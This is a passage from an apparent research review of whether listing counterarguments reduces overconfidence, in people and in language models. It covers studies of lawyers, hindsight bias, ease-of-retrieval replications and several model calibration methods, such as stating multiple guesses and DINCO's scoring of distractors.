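Beyth-Marom and Lichtenstein also asked people to list supporting and contradicting reasons for ten new questions before answering them, but calibration did not improve. Lichtenstein had co-written the 1980 study, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the result. The task was somewhat narrower, since people listed reasons for and against only one given answer, while those who improved most in 1980 had considered both answers. Even so, the result suggests that the original effect depends a good deal on the details of the procedure.

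The largest study outside the laboratory also found no benefit. *Insightful or Wishful* (Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues, 2010) reported on 481 American lawyers who predicted the outcomes of their own cases. Each lawyer picked a case due to go to trial within 6 to 12 months, named the minimum outcome that would count as a win, and stated the probability of achieving at least that. The researchers asked 212 of them, chosen at random, to first give reasons why they might fail. After the cases ended, the researchers called the lawyers to learn the results.

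Mean confidence was 64.3% in both groups (p = 0.98, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 98% of the time). The lawyers achieved their goals in about 57% of cases, so they were overconfident by about 7 points. The reasons also didn't help where overconfidence was worst. Among lawyers who gave themselves more than a 60% chance, the average estimate was 75.7% with reasons and 76.6% without, and both groups were significantly overconfident.

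The one exception was among lawyers who put their chances of success below 45%. Those who had not given reasons were much too pessimistic, while those who had were well calibrated. With only 38 and 27 lawyers in the two groups, this difference is probably chance. The groups gave nearly the same estimates, averaging 26.4% without reasons and 27.8% with them, but the reported statistics imply success rates of about 55% and 37%. Writing down a reason months earlier is unlikely to have caused that gap. It might have changed which lawyers gave low estimates, but similar shares did so in both groups (14% and 13%).

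Even so, the lawyers study doesn't contradict the 1980 results as much as it seems to. The lawyers' estimates varied so widely that the reasons could have raised or lowered mean confidence by almost 4 points. In the 1980 study, mean confidence fell by only 2.3 points when people listed every reason they could think of and by 0.9 when they wrote one contrary reason. The lawyers study rules out a large fall in confidence, but it was too small to detect changes like these. Also, most of the reduction in overconfidence in 1980 came from people getting more answers right, which was hardly possible for the lawyers because they had already fixed their goals.

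Other null results are harder to weigh. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Allwood and Granhag, in which arguments against the chosen answer didn't affect calibration. They also cite a 2000 study by Newby-Clark and others, in which imagining pessimistic scenarios didn't reduce people's undue optimism about their own plans. Both results support the sceptics, since the tasks resemble the one in the 1980 study or its natural extension to forecasts.

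Fischhoff and MacGregor's 1982 paper on forecasts, which Sieck and colleagues cite as a failed replication, may be weaker evidence. In three experiments, people predicted events in the coming month, such as elections and sports results, and stated their confidence. According to Perceptronics' summary, the results were almost the same as for general-knowledge questions of similar difficulty. That shows forecasters are overconfident in the usual way. But the summary mentions no request for contrary reasons, so we can't tell from it whether, or how much, such reasons helped.

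Less direct methods have also had modest effects. Hu and Simmons (2023) describe experiments in which Soll and Klayman asked people for a range that they thought contained some quantity. Asking for the lower and upper ends separately should make people search their knowledge twice and find more varied evidence. Hu and Simmons report that this only "slightly mitigated" overconfidence, although they count the 1980 study among the cases where more explicit instructions worked.

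### Tricky questions and random error

If overconfidence doesn't come from neglecting contrary evidence, that would help explain why contrary reasons do little to reduce it. Two other possible explanations for overconfidence are tricky questions and random error. When people aren't sure of an answer, they often use a rule that usually works, such as picking the more familiar city as the larger one. Their confidence may reflect how often the rule works in everyday life. A test with unusually many exceptions to the rule would then make them look overconfident, even if their confidence was appropriate for ordinary questions.

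The questions in the 1980 study give this explanation some support. Koriat and colleagues took them from an earlier experiment, in which the share of people who answered correctly ranged from 32% to 97% depending on the question. Guessing would get half of two-choice questions right, so a question that only 32% get right must mislead people. Asking for contrary reasons may not help much with such a question, because someone who knows the rule but not the exception has little contrary evidence to recall.

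Random error can have the same effect. Suppose people have an accurate inner probability but state a number that is 0.1 too high or too low at random. When they have no idea which answer is right, their inner probability is 0.5. The scale goes no lower than 0.5, so they state 0.5 half the time and 0.6 the other half. Their mean confidence is 0.55 but they are right only half the time, so they are overconfident by 0.05 without any bias in how they use evidence. On questions they are sure to get right, the error can only lower the number, so they seem underconfident by the same amount.

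Real data show this pattern of overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argue that statistical artefacts account for most of it. One comes from the ends of the confidence scale. Another arises because researchers calculate overconfidence by subtracting the share of right answers from mean confidence, so people who get unusually few answers right by bad luck seem overconfident, and lucky people seem underconfident. Juslin and colleagues reviewed studies of two-choice questions and found that the hard–easy effect nearly disappeared after they corrected for these two artefacts. They also found that representative and selected questions gave different results, even allowing for difficulty.

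Juslin and colleagues concluded that the data offer "very little support" for a bias in how people process evidence. They also questioned whether a one-sided search of memory explains overconfidence. People tend to be overconfident when they get fewer than about 75% of answers right, and underconfident when they get more than that. To explain both tendencies by how people search memory, we would have to suppose that they switch from seeking confirming evidence to seeking disconfirming evidence when the questions get easier. That seems unlikely, whereas random error produces both tendencies. The people in the 1980 study got around 63% right under ordinary instructions, so Juslin and colleagues would expect them to be overconfident even if they had neglected no evidence.

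On this account, a request that leads people to state lower confidence would make them look better on a hard or tricky test but make them worse on ordinary questions. Contrary reasons could still help a little if they made people think again and average out some of their error. But that benefit would come from thinking again, which doesn't require contrary reasons.

Defenders of the neglect view reply with evidence from simulations and experiments. In *Underweighting Alternatives and Overconfidence*, McKenzie (1997) used computer simulations to show that giving too little weight to the alternative is enough to produce overconfidence under quite general conditions. He also reanalysed two studies of simulated medical diagnosis and found similar differences between people who took the alternative into account and people who gave it too little weight. But random error is also enough to produce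 overconfidence, so the simulations show only that neglect could be a cause. Experiments that change how people consider the evidence are more informative. Sieck and colleagues found that people became less overconfident when they rated each answer separately. Error in the stated numbers alone would not easily explain this result.

Studies that use harder or randomly chosen questions are also evidence against the idea that tricky questions explain all overconfidence. Juslin and colleagues list *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments* (Brenner, Koehler and colleagues, 1996) among several papers that found overconfidence on difficult questions, but they reply that difficulty alone can create it. More recently, in *Known Unknowns*, Walters, Fernbach and colleagues drew questions at random from a database of 778,169 and still found overconfidence of about 5 points. That is about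 half of what Koriat and colleagues found, so the choice of questions may well explain part of the effect.

The lawyers who put their chances below 45% gave an average estimate of 27% but won 48% of the time, while those with high estimates won less often than they expected. Random error would produce both results. It doesn't easily explain why the lawyers were overconfident on average, because the scale ran from 0 to 100% and most estimates were well away from the ends.

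### Ignoring what one doesn't know

Walters and colleagues propose that people are overconfident partly because they don't think about the information they lack. Suppose someone has to say which of four cars has the largest engine and picks the Nissan Altima. A contrary reason would be evidence that the answer is the Mazda CX-5. But the person may have no such evidence because they don't know what a CX-5 is. They should still be much less sure than someone who knows all four cars.

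In their first study, 134 students answered trivia questions, listed the thoughts that made them more or less confident, and later rated how far each thought concerned something unknown. For each extra point on this seven-point scale, confidence was about 3 points lower and overconfidence about 4 points lower. How strongly the thoughts favoured the chosen answer did not significantly predict overconfidence. However, people who already felt unsure may have listed more unknowns.

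The researchers then ran two experiments to compare the two remedies. Some people wrote two reasons supporting answers they had rejected, and others listed two pieces of missing information that would help them decide. In the first experiment, 254 students answered eight four-choice questions, either with one of these tasks or with neither. In the second, 250 people answered ten two-choice questions without a task and then ten more with one. The table gives percentages, and arrows show the change within the same group.

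| Questions | Added task | Share right | Mean confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-choice | None | 37.6 | 61.1 | 23.5 |
| Four-choice | Reasons for other answers | 44.2 | 61.4 | 17.2 |
| Four-choice | Unknowns | 41.3 | 56.8 | 15.5 |
| Two-choice | Reasons for other answers | 63.5 → 62.6 | 68.0 → 66.0 | 4.5 → 3.4 |
| Two-choice | Unknowns | 62.3 → 62.0 | 67.8 → 62.8 | 5.5 → 0.8 |

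Listing unknowns significantly reduced overconfidence in both experiments. Listing reasons for the other answers did not, although the effect was close to significant in the first (p = 0.07). The difference between the two remedies in how much they reduced overconfidence was not significant in either experiment (p = 0.16 in the second), so the evidence for Walters and colleagues' conclusion that considering unknowns works better is weaker than it looks. Listing unknowns did lower confidence more, but that helps only when people are too confident.

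The second experiment suggests that listing unknowns lowers confidence mainly where people are overconfident. The questions covered nine subjects, and people were overconfident on four of them, including calories and atomic weights. On those four, listing unknowns cut overconfidence from 15.3 to 6.8 points. On the other five, where people were well calibrated or underconfident, it fell only from −2.6 to −3.9. The difference between the two effects narrowly missed significance (p = 0.063). Being told to write down two things you don't know is a fairly strong hint to be less confident, but if the difference is real, people were not just responding to that hint.

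The explanation in terms of unknowns fits the first experiment less well. Walters and colleagues expected thinking about unknowns to reduce overconfidence only by lowering confidence, since noticing a gap in your knowledge gives you no new reason to change your answer. But nearly half of the 8-point reduction in overconfidence came from a higher share of right answers. That rise was not statistically significant and may have been luck, in which case the true benefit was closer to 4 points.

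### Stakes, effort and accuracy

Those who still think that considering contrary reasons helps could argue that the lawyers were a special case. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues suggest that lawyers may resist contrary reasons because they want to win and have to persuade clients and courts. In earlier experiments they cite, people did become less biased after considering the weaknesses of their side, but those people were arguing simulated cases assigned by an experimenter. The researchers also suggest that the lawyers may have fixed on a desirable outcome and then adjusted too little for uncertainty.

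The study has some evidence that stakes matter. Lawyers for plaintiffs in civil cases, who often get paid only if they win, were 65% confident on average but succeeded 52% of the time. Lawyers for civil defendants were equally confident and succeeded 63% of the time. But plaintiffs' lawyers may have had harder cases, and a lawyer who loses money on a bad case has a good reason to judge cases accurately. Even if high stakes make people more overconfident, contrary reasons may still help. Hoch's business students had a large personal stake in their job searches, and contrary reasons improved their forecasts.

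The lawyers may also have put too little effort into the task. Eighteen of the 212 refused to give any reasons, but the other 92% complied, so the refusals can't have hidden much of an effect. The small number of reasons is a more plausible explanation. Of the lawyers who gave reasons, 42% gave only one, while the largest improvement in the 1980 study came from people who wrote about three per question. But even one contrary reason slightly improved calibration in that study, and more than half of the lawyers who gave reasons gave at least two.

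Another possibility is that the lawyers had already thought of everything they wrote. Their most common first reasons were weaknesses in the facts of the case (38%) and unpredictable judges or juries (25%), which any competent lawyer considers while preparing for trial. Only 3% began with the skill or preparation of the lawyers involved. If so, the request brought nothing new to mind, and their overconfidence must have had another cause.

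The most promising reply to the hint explanation concerns accuracy. A hint to state lower numbers shouldn't help anyone choose the right answer, but thinking of evidence for another answer might. The rise in right answers in the 1980 study fits this, though it was not significant. (Walters and colleagues make it look larger than it was. They report that 69.7% of answers were right when people listed reasons, but that is the mean confidence, and the correct figure is 66.9%.)

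Their own four-choice experiment gives the reply much better support. People who wrote reasons for the answers they had rejected scored 6.6 points higher than people with no added task (p = 0.01) and were no less confident, which is close to the opposite of what a hint would do. But the improvement disappeared in the two-choice experiment, where accuracy fell slightly and confidence dropped by 2 points. People may gain more from reconsidering when there are three other answers to choose from, but this is a guess, because the two experiments also differed in their questions and participants.

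A hint that they could be wrong might raise people's accuracy by making them check their answers more carefully, but people rarely improve when merely urged to try harder. The two-choice experiment tests more directly whether people take the request as a hint, because a hint should have made them underconfident on the five subjects where they weren't overconfident to begin with. Contrary reasons had no significant effect on those subjects, or on the four where people were overconfident and had the most to gain.

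## The case that struggling for counterarguments raises confidence

Some psychologists think that asking people for counterarguments can make them more confident. Suppose someone believes the Sabines were part of ancient Rome and has to give ten reasons why they might not have been. If they get stuck after two or three, they could take this as a sign that there isn't much to be said against their answer and become surer of it.

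If this is right, easily thinking of a few counterarguments should lower confidence, while struggling to produce a long list should raise it, even though the long list contains more evidence against the answer. Neither of the other views predicts this. If people neglect contrary evidence, a long list should help them most, and if a request for counterarguments hints that the answer is wrong, asking for ten is a stronger hint than asking for two.

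### Two thoughts or ten

In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) tested the idea on hindsight bias. Fifty-six students read about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some did not learn how it ended and estimated the probability that one side would win. Others read that one side had won, listed either 2 or 10 ways the other side could have won, and estimated the probability of that other outcome.

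In a second experiment, 79 students estimated how likely they would have considered the actual outcome if they hadn't known it. The experiment also included a group who knew the outcome but listed nothing. More hindsight bias means a lower estimate in the first experiment and a higher one in the second.

| Group | Experiment 1: probability of the other outcome | Experiment 2: probability of the actual outcome |
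|---|---|---|
| Did not know the outcome | 55% | 48% |
| Knew it, listed nothing | – | 58% |
| Knew it, listed 2 thoughts | 45% | 54% |
| Knew it, listed 10 thoughts | 24% | 68% |

In both experiments, students who had to list ten thoughts showed the most bias. They were more biased than students who listed two by about 1.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 1.1 in the second, which is a very large difference for psychology. They were also significantly more biased than students who listed none, which is the best evidence of a backfire.

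The evidence that listing two thoughts helps is much weaker. Students who listed two showed no significant hindsight bias compared with students who didn't know the outcome, but they also didn't differ significantly from students who knew the outcome and listed nothing. With about 20 people in each group, the experiment was too small to tell whether listing two thoughts reduced the bias or did nothing.

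The students in the second experiment also rated how hard it was to list their thoughts, from 1 to 7. The median rating was 6 among those asked for ten thoughts and 3 among those asked for two. The harder students found the task, the more likely they thought the actual outcome had been (a correlation of 0.78). Part of this correlation reflects the difference between the two groups, but that difference alone could produce a correlation of only about 0.49. Difficulty therefore seems to have mattered within the groups too, as the theory predicts. However, students rated the difficulty last, so some may have called the task hard because they already thought the outcome was inevitable.

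### Difficulty as evidence

The theory grew out of research on the availability heuristic. In 1973 Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. *Ease of Retrieval as Information* (Schwarz, Bless and colleagues, 1991) pointed out that the classic experiments had not really tested this. People usually recall more examples when recall is easy, so participants might have been relying on the number of examples rather than how easily they recalled them.

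To separate the two, Schwarz and colleagues asked 40 students in Germany to describe 6 or 12 occasions when they had behaved either assertively or unassertively, and then to rate their own assertiveness on a ten-point scale. Students who described assertive behaviour rated themselves 6.3 on average after six examples and 5.2 after twelve. Those who described unassertive behaviour rated themselves 5.2 after six and 6.2 after twelve. The pattern narrowly missed significance (p < 0.07), but a smaller, significant version appeared in an experiment with 158 students.

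In a third experiment, 78 students listened to music that supposedly made certain memories easier to recall. When they could attribute the ease or difficulty of the task to the music, the earlier pattern reversed, and students who recalled twelve occasions when they had been assertive rated themselves as more assertive than those who recalled six. This suggests that people use difficulty as evidence only when they think it reflects something about themselves.

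Schwarz and colleagues also considered a simpler explanation, that people asked for twelve examples run out of good ones and are swayed by the poor ones at the end. Judges rated the last two examples from a sample of students and found those from the longer lists at least as good as those from the shorter lists. Sanna and colleagues did not report a similar check. One of their students suggested that the Gurkhas could have tried to assassinate British commanders. If the longer lists contained many ideas like this, students may have judged a Gurkha victory unlikely mainly because the ideas were weak, rather than because they were hard to find.

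If you search thoroughly for evidence against your answer and find very little, you have some reason to be more confident. Participants in these experiments went wrong by ignoring where their difficulty came from. In the first war experiment, students asked for ten thoughts listed about seven on average. Seven would have been enough if the target had been seven, and an arbitrary target isn't evidence about how the war could have gone.

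### Other backfire studies

Sanna and Schwarz later reported the effect in several other settings. In *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias* (2002), written with Small, they used two methods to make people feel that alternative outcomes were hard to think of. Some people listed many thoughts, while others contracted their brow muscles as if concentrating hard. Both groups rated the known outcome as more likely than did people who had listed two thoughts or kept their brows relaxed.

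In *Debiasing the hindsight bias* (2003), Sanna and Schwarz asked people for 4 or 12 ways that a college football game or the 2000 US presidential election could have turned out differently. Asking for 12 increased hindsight bias, except among people who attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge, for whom the trend was reversed. Sanna and Schwarz (2004) proposed that thinking of 12 ways to fail has the same effect as thinking of 3 ways to succeed.

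Kadous, Krische and Sedor (2006) found a milder version of the effect in financial forecasts. In *Using counter-explanation to limit analysts' forecast optimism*, they asked analysts to explain why managers' plans could fail. Analysts who gave a few explanations made less optimistic forecasts than analysts who gave none, but analysts who had to give many did not. They therefore found a lost benefit, which is less worrying than a backfire. Less optimistic forecasts are also not necessarily more accurate.

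### Failed replications

Psychologists have tested the general claim that people judge by how easily examples come to mind far more often than they have tested whether struggling for counterarguments raises confidence. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2018), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, combined 263 studies in which people listed few or many examples and then made a judgement. The average effect was medium-sized. Correcting for publication bias, journals' tendency to publish positive results and leave out null ones, reduced it by up to a third.

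They also found that the feeling of ease accounted for only a third to a half of the effect, so something else must contribute. One suggestion is that people who have to list many examples also think of more examples that point the other way. Someone struggling to find a tenth counterargument might similarly start thinking of replies to the first nine.

The psychologist Uli Schimmack argues that publication bias could explain the whole effect. In *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?*, a post on the blog Replication Index, he reanalysed Weingarten and Hutchinson's data and then ran a new meta-analysis of published studies. A small study can reach statistical significance only if it finds a large effect. If journals favour significant results, small published studies will therefore show larger effects than large studies do. Schimmack measured this trend and extended it to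 an imaginary study so large that it had no sampling error, for which the estimated effect was close to zero.

He also notes that 83% of the published tests were significant, and estimates that only about 8% would be if every test researchers had run were available. He argues that Weingarten and Hutchinson's corrected estimate was higher partly because seven data points representing fewer than 100 people strongly influenced it. Schimmack's method attributes the whole trend to publication bias, but small studies may find larger effects for other reasons, such as more carefully chosen tasks. He accepts that 36 of the studies had results strong enough that they may reflect real effects.

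Large replications avoid most of these statistical problems, and they count against the theory. Schimmack reports that Yeager and colleagues (2019) repeated the assertiveness experiment with about 1,300 Americans and found no significant effect. Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer (2021) repeated it with 661 people, in what Schimmack calls the first preregistered direct replication, and also found no significant effect. With that many people, they would probably have detected an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which is half the corrected estimate that Schimmack attributes to Weingarten and Hutchinson.

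Groncki and colleagues also ran three studies of eyewitnesses, which are especially relevant because they measured people's confidence in their own decisions. In one, 343 people identified a suspect and then gave either few or many reasons for their choice. In the other two, with 350 and 312 people, witnesses gave few or many examples of having a strong or weak memory. None of this affected their confidence. Yet in three of the four studies, including the replication, people found the longer task harder, so they evidently noticed the difficulty but drew no conclusion from it.

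Defenders of the theory can reply that people have settled views of their own assertiveness, and that the feeling of difficulty matters more on unfamiliar topics, such as an 1814 war in Nepal that few students know much about. Schimmack makes a similar point about some of the more convincing studies. In one, people who recalled a few cheap products thought a shop was cheaper than people who recalled many did. The reply is plausible, but no large preregistered study seems to have tested the hindsight backfire itself.

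### Doubts about the original data

Concerns about data in some of Sanna's papers are another reason to want an independent replication. The psychologist Uri Simonsohn raised them before Sanna resigned from the University of Michigan in May 2012. The reason for the resignation is not public. The University of North Carolina, where Sanna worked earlier, formed a committee to investigate the concerns but never released its findings, according to Retraction Watch's *"Invalid data" prompt retraction of another paper from psychologist Sanna* (2012).

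Lawrence Sanna had eight retracted papers by January 2013, according to Retraction Watch's *Retraction eight appears for social psychologist Lawrence Sanna*. The eighth was about ease of retrieval. According to its retraction notice, the data were "invalid" and Sanna took sole responsibility.

The hindsight studies are not among the retracted papers named in Retraction Watch's posts, and there is no public finding that their data are wrong. Schimmack still counted them as unretracted in *Aber bitte ohne Sanna* (2021). But he found that all nine effects from Sanna's papers in the 2018 meta-analysis, including those from the war experiments, were larger than one standard deviation. He calculated that chance alone was very unlikely to make them so much larger than other researchers' effects.

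Schwarz replied in the comments that he had no reason to doubt the patterns would replicate. He argued that the theory predicts only the direction of an effect, and that the size should vary with the topic and the people. He also wrote that he and Sanna had planned the hindsight experiments together, but that Sanna had run them in North Carolina without him present. His confidence therefore rests mainly on the wider research on ease of retrieval, which has done badly in large replications.

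The backfire is therefore unconfirmed. Nearly all the direct evidence comes from small studies by one pair of collaborators, one of whom has had other papers retracted over invalid data. The best independent evidence, from the financial analysts, shows only that a long list can fail to help. None of the hindsight studies compared people's confidence with how often they were right, so even if the backfire is real, it might not make calibration worse.

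### How many reasons to ask for

The usual advice based on the theory is to ask people for only a few counterarguments. The results from the financial analysts support this advice, and it is easy to follow. But in the 1980 study by Koriat and colleagues, calibration improved most when people listed every reason they could think of and could stop whenever they ran out. Many people in that study also found it hard to write even one contradicting reason, yet the group's calibration improved, which is hard to reconcile with the view that difficulty raises confidence.

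Letting people list whatever counterarguments come to mind, with no required number, fits both sets of results. Having someone else supply the counterarguments should also avoid the problem, because people wouldn't have to struggle to find them. This is an inference from the theory, and the backfire experiments don't show whether it works.

### Counterarguments without effort

A language model can write ten fluent counterarguments as easily as two. If the theory is right, the model should not show the backfire, because it has no difficulty that would make counterarguments seem scarce. Writing ten should lower its confidence at least as much as writing two. If ease also counts as evidence, ten should lower it even further, because counterarguments that come easily seem plentiful.

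This could create the opposite problem for an overseer. When people struggle to find counterarguments, the difficulty may be somewhat informative, since good objections are probably harder to find against a right answer than against a wrong one. An answerer that can produce ten plausible objections to anything loses that information, so its confidence might fall about equally on right and wrong answers, as in the step from Reporter A to Reporter B. To avoid this, it would have to judge the strength of each objection, because neither their number nor the ease of writing them would help.

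Researchers could test the prediction by asking a model for either two or ten counterarguments to the same answers and comparing its stated confidence. If longer lists made the model more confident, the human explanation would not obviously apply. The cause would probably be something else, such as how the model's stated confidence relates to the arguments it writes.

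## The case for asking models to argue against their own answers

Each token that a language model writes depends on the text so far, so evidence against an answer may have little effect if the model learned it in training but hasn't written it down. Prompting the model to write out that evidence should make it affect what the model writes next. Koriat and colleagues hoped that listing reasons would have a similar effect on people. If this works, it is a very easy remedy to apply, because it needs no extra training and no access to the model's internals.

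Prompts that borrow the human technique usually take the model through three steps. A typical version would be:

1. Answer the question, and give the probability that your answer is right.
2. Suppose your answer turns out to be wrong. List the best reasons why, or name the most plausible rival answers.
3. Weigh these against your answer and give a final probability.

Some researchers don't ask the model for an initial probability, or ask for rival answers before it has settled on an answer. Several studies measured accuracy or how models look for evidence instead of measuring confidence. These studies support the case less directly, because only a change in the model's confidence directly shows whether a prompt makes it more honestly uncertain.

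### Several guesses before a probability

Tian and colleagues tried a version of this in 2023, citing the psychologists' work on considering the opposite. They asked the model for its four best guesses and the probability that each was right, then took the guess with the highest probability as its answer. The model gave no reasons against that answer, but it had to come up with alternatives.

They compared this with asking for one guess and one probability on trivia questions (TriviaQA), science exam questions (SciQ) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The table shows how ECE changed from one guess to four.

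| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.068 → 0.054 | 0.234 → 0.065 | 0.389 → 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.024 → 0.041 | 0.201 → 0.056 | 0.350 → 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | 0.049 → 0.075 | 0.265 → 0.151 | 0.440 → 0.372 |
| Claude 2 | 0.072 → 0.072 | 0.204 → 0.048 | 0.345 → 0.274 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.071 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.105 | 0.386 → 0.231 |

Calibration improved greatly on the science questions, somewhat on the misconceptions, and not at all on the trivia questions, where the models were already well calibrated.

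However, the improvement on the science questions seems to have come almost entirely from the models stating lower confidence. Tian and colleagues also rescaled each model's confidence with a formula fitted to some of the questions. After rescaling, the five models' mean Brier score on SciQ was 0.213 with either one guess or four. To measure discrimination, they calculated how accurate the remaining answers would be if someone rejected the least confident ones, averaged over every cut-off. Four guesses did slightly worse than one on SciQ (0.72 against 0.73) and clearly worse on TruthfulQA (0.48 against 0.53).

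This is close to the step from Reporter A to Reporter B. A simple explanation is that the probabilities of rival answers can't add up to more than 1, so listing four leaves less probability for the first. Lower probabilities still help an overseer who has no past results to use for rescaling them.

Newer models have responded less consistently. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, asked six models for ten guesses each. They compared the results with a simpler measure, the probability that a model assigns to "yes" when asked whether its answer is right. Asking for guesses improved ECE for three models and worsened it for the other three. On hard factual questions, ECE fell from 0.55 to 0.34 for GPT-4.1 but rose from 0.41 to 0.54 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Discrimination was worse for five of the six. The simpler measure here used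 token probabilities, whereas the one in the 2023 experiment used a stated number.

### Distractors from another source

*Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) gave models the rival answers. Nine models from the GPT-4, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families answered each question twice, first freely and then by choosing between the right answer and three distractors written by GPT-4o-mini. They also stated their confidence from 0 to 100. The questions came from three sets, which from easiest to hardest were TriviaQA, FaVIQ and SimpleQA. The table shows three of the models.

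| Model | Questions | Share right | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | SimpleQA | 35% → 73% | 0.450 → 0.037 |
| GPT-4o | FaVIQ | 56% → 81% | 0.315 → 0.036 |
| GPT-4o | TriviaQA | 90% → 96% | 0.071 → 0.083 |
| GPT-4o-mini | SimpleQA | 8% → 47% | 0.750 → 0.320 |
| GPT-4o-mini | FaVIQ | 47% → 70% | 0.426 → 0.161 |
| GPT-4o-mini | TriviaQA | 81% → 88% | 0.104 → 0.065 |
| Llama 3 8B | SimpleQA | 5% → 44% | 0.810 → 0.361 |
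| Llama 3 8B | FaVIQ | 31% → 59% | 0.587 → 0.282 |
| Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA | 67% → 79% | 0.221 → 0.113 |

ECE fell mainly because accuracy rose. The prompt told the models that the right answer was among the four options, so even random guessing would have got 25% right. If GPT-4o-mini was overconfident throughout on SimpleQA, which is likely with calibration errors this large, its mean confidence was roughly its accuracy plus its ECE, or about 83% without the options and 79% with them. On that estimate, its confidence fell by about 4 percentage points while its accuracy rose by 39. An overseer who could write a list that was sure to include the right answer would also need the model's confidence much less.

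The distractors harmed calibration in two cases, both on TriviaQA. ECE rose from 0.071 to 0.083 for GPT-4o and from 0.025 to 0.048 for GPT-4-turbo, although both models got more answers right. Chhikara suggests that the options inflated the models' confidence on easy questions, but that can't fully explain GPT-4o's error. GPT-4o got 95.6% right, so even if it had been certain of every answer, it would have been overconfident by only 4.4 points, about half of the measured error. The rest must be underconfidence. The prompt may have contributed, since one of its examples gave a confidence of only 91 that Paris is the capital of France.

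The options also led models to abandon some right answers. On FaVIQ, Llama 3.1 8B gained 776 right answers and lost 184.

### Rating rivals one at a time

A model can also write its own distractors, with no guarantee that any of the options is right. Wang and Stengel-Eskin's method, DINCO, has the model do this and rate each distractor separately. They start from the observation that models tend to accept claims they know little about. A model that has never come across a certain person might give 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. Those ratings add up to more than 100%, which suggests that neither deserves much trust.

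DINCO therefore divides the confidence in the chosen answer, f₀, by the total confidence in all the candidates:

$$\frac{f_0}{\max\left(1,\; f_0+\sum_i w_i f_i\right)}$$

Here f_i is the confidence in distractor i. The weight w_i comes from a small separate model and is lower if the distractor repeats another one or doesn't contradict the chosen answer. If the total is less than 1, the original confidence is unchanged.

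Suppose someone asks when a bridge in a small town opened. The model answers 1931 with a confidence of 0.8. It then writes four distractors and rates "1928" at 0.6, "in 1928" at 0.6, "1935" at 0.5 and "the early 1930s" at 0.9. The first two mean the same thing, so each counts half. The last is not counted because it is compatible with 1931. The total is 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.9, and dividing the original 0.8 by this total gives a corrected confidence of about 0.42.

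If the model also gives 0.8 to its answer about a famous bridge, but only 0.05 to each of three rival answers, the total is 0.95, so the confidence stays at 0.8. Finally, DINCO averages the corrected confidence with the share of five new responses that agree with the answer. If three of five agree about the small bridge and all five agree about the famous one, the final figures are 0.51 and 0.90. An overseer who would otherwise have seen 0.8 for both answers can now tell that the one about the small bridge needs checking.

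Sieck and colleagues did nearly the same calculation with their students' separate ratings and found a similar benefit. The table shows ECE, then AUROC, for four methods: confidence in the chosen answer alone, that confidence divided by the total, agreement among ten responses, and the full method. The first four models answered questions from TriviaQA, and the last two answered questions from SimpleQA.

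| Model | Chosen answer alone | Divided by total | Agreement | DINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.240, 0.817 | 0.171, 0.853 | 0.236, 0.785 | 0.097, 0.879 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.387, 0.720 | 0.084, 0.806 | 0.233, 0.780 | 0.177, 0.835 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.189, 0.826 | 0.168, 0.845 | 0.065, 0.808 | 0.044, 0.864 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.300, 0.702 | 0.218, 0.791 | 0.303, 0.713 | 0.121, 0.817 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.547, 0.644 | 0.164, 0.729 | 0.220, 0.750 | 0.089, 0.786 |
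| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.409, 0.617 | 0.105, 0.662 | 0.170, 0.748 | 0.088, 0.762 |

This is probably the best evidence that considering rival answers can make a model's confidence more useful. Dividing by the total improved both calibration and discrimination for all six models, so it did more than lower their confidence scores. The method also works on longer text. When Qwen3 8B wrote short biographies, DINCO reduced the ECE of its individual claims from 0.433 to 0.076 and raised AUROC from 0.625 to 0.767.

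But these results depend on more than a prompt. All the measures in the table except agreement use token probabilities, which companies don't always provide. When Wang and Stengel-Eskin used only the numbers that the two larger models wrote, DINCO was still better calibrated than agreement among responses but discriminated worse. Its AUROC for GPT-4.1 was 0.605, compared with 0.750 for agreement. The weights were also essential. Without them, dividing by the total raised Qwen3 8B's ECE to 0.358, which is worse than not dividing.

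The model doesn't write any counterarguments in this method either, and the researchers' formula, rather than the model itself, revises the model's confidence. Wang and Stengel-Eskin argue that separate ratings are important because a model that sees all the candidates together can use simple arithmetic to make its ratings add up to 1, which hides the inconsistency. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) examines the separate question of whether a model is also more confident in an answer when it appears as the model's own.

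### "Could you be wrong?"

*Could you be wrong* (Hills, 2025) stays closer to the human technique. Hills argues that models contain a great deal of information about biases and conflicting evidence, but that their answers omit it unless prompted. Hills asked ChatGPT-4o "could you be wrong?" after it had answered, and looked at what it added.

In one case, the model had to assign words to the names Sara and John. It gave "home" and "children" to Sara and "salary" and "career" to John, then explained in its second response that it had followed gender stereotypes. In another, it answered a multiple-choice question about a disorder of a nonexistent organ and pointed out that the disorder seemed fictional only after the follow-up. The third case was about the claim that too much choice makes people less satisfied. The model first presented the effect as well established, then described the controversy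 over whether it is real after the follow-up. A meta-analysis of 50 experiments had found an average effect close to zero.

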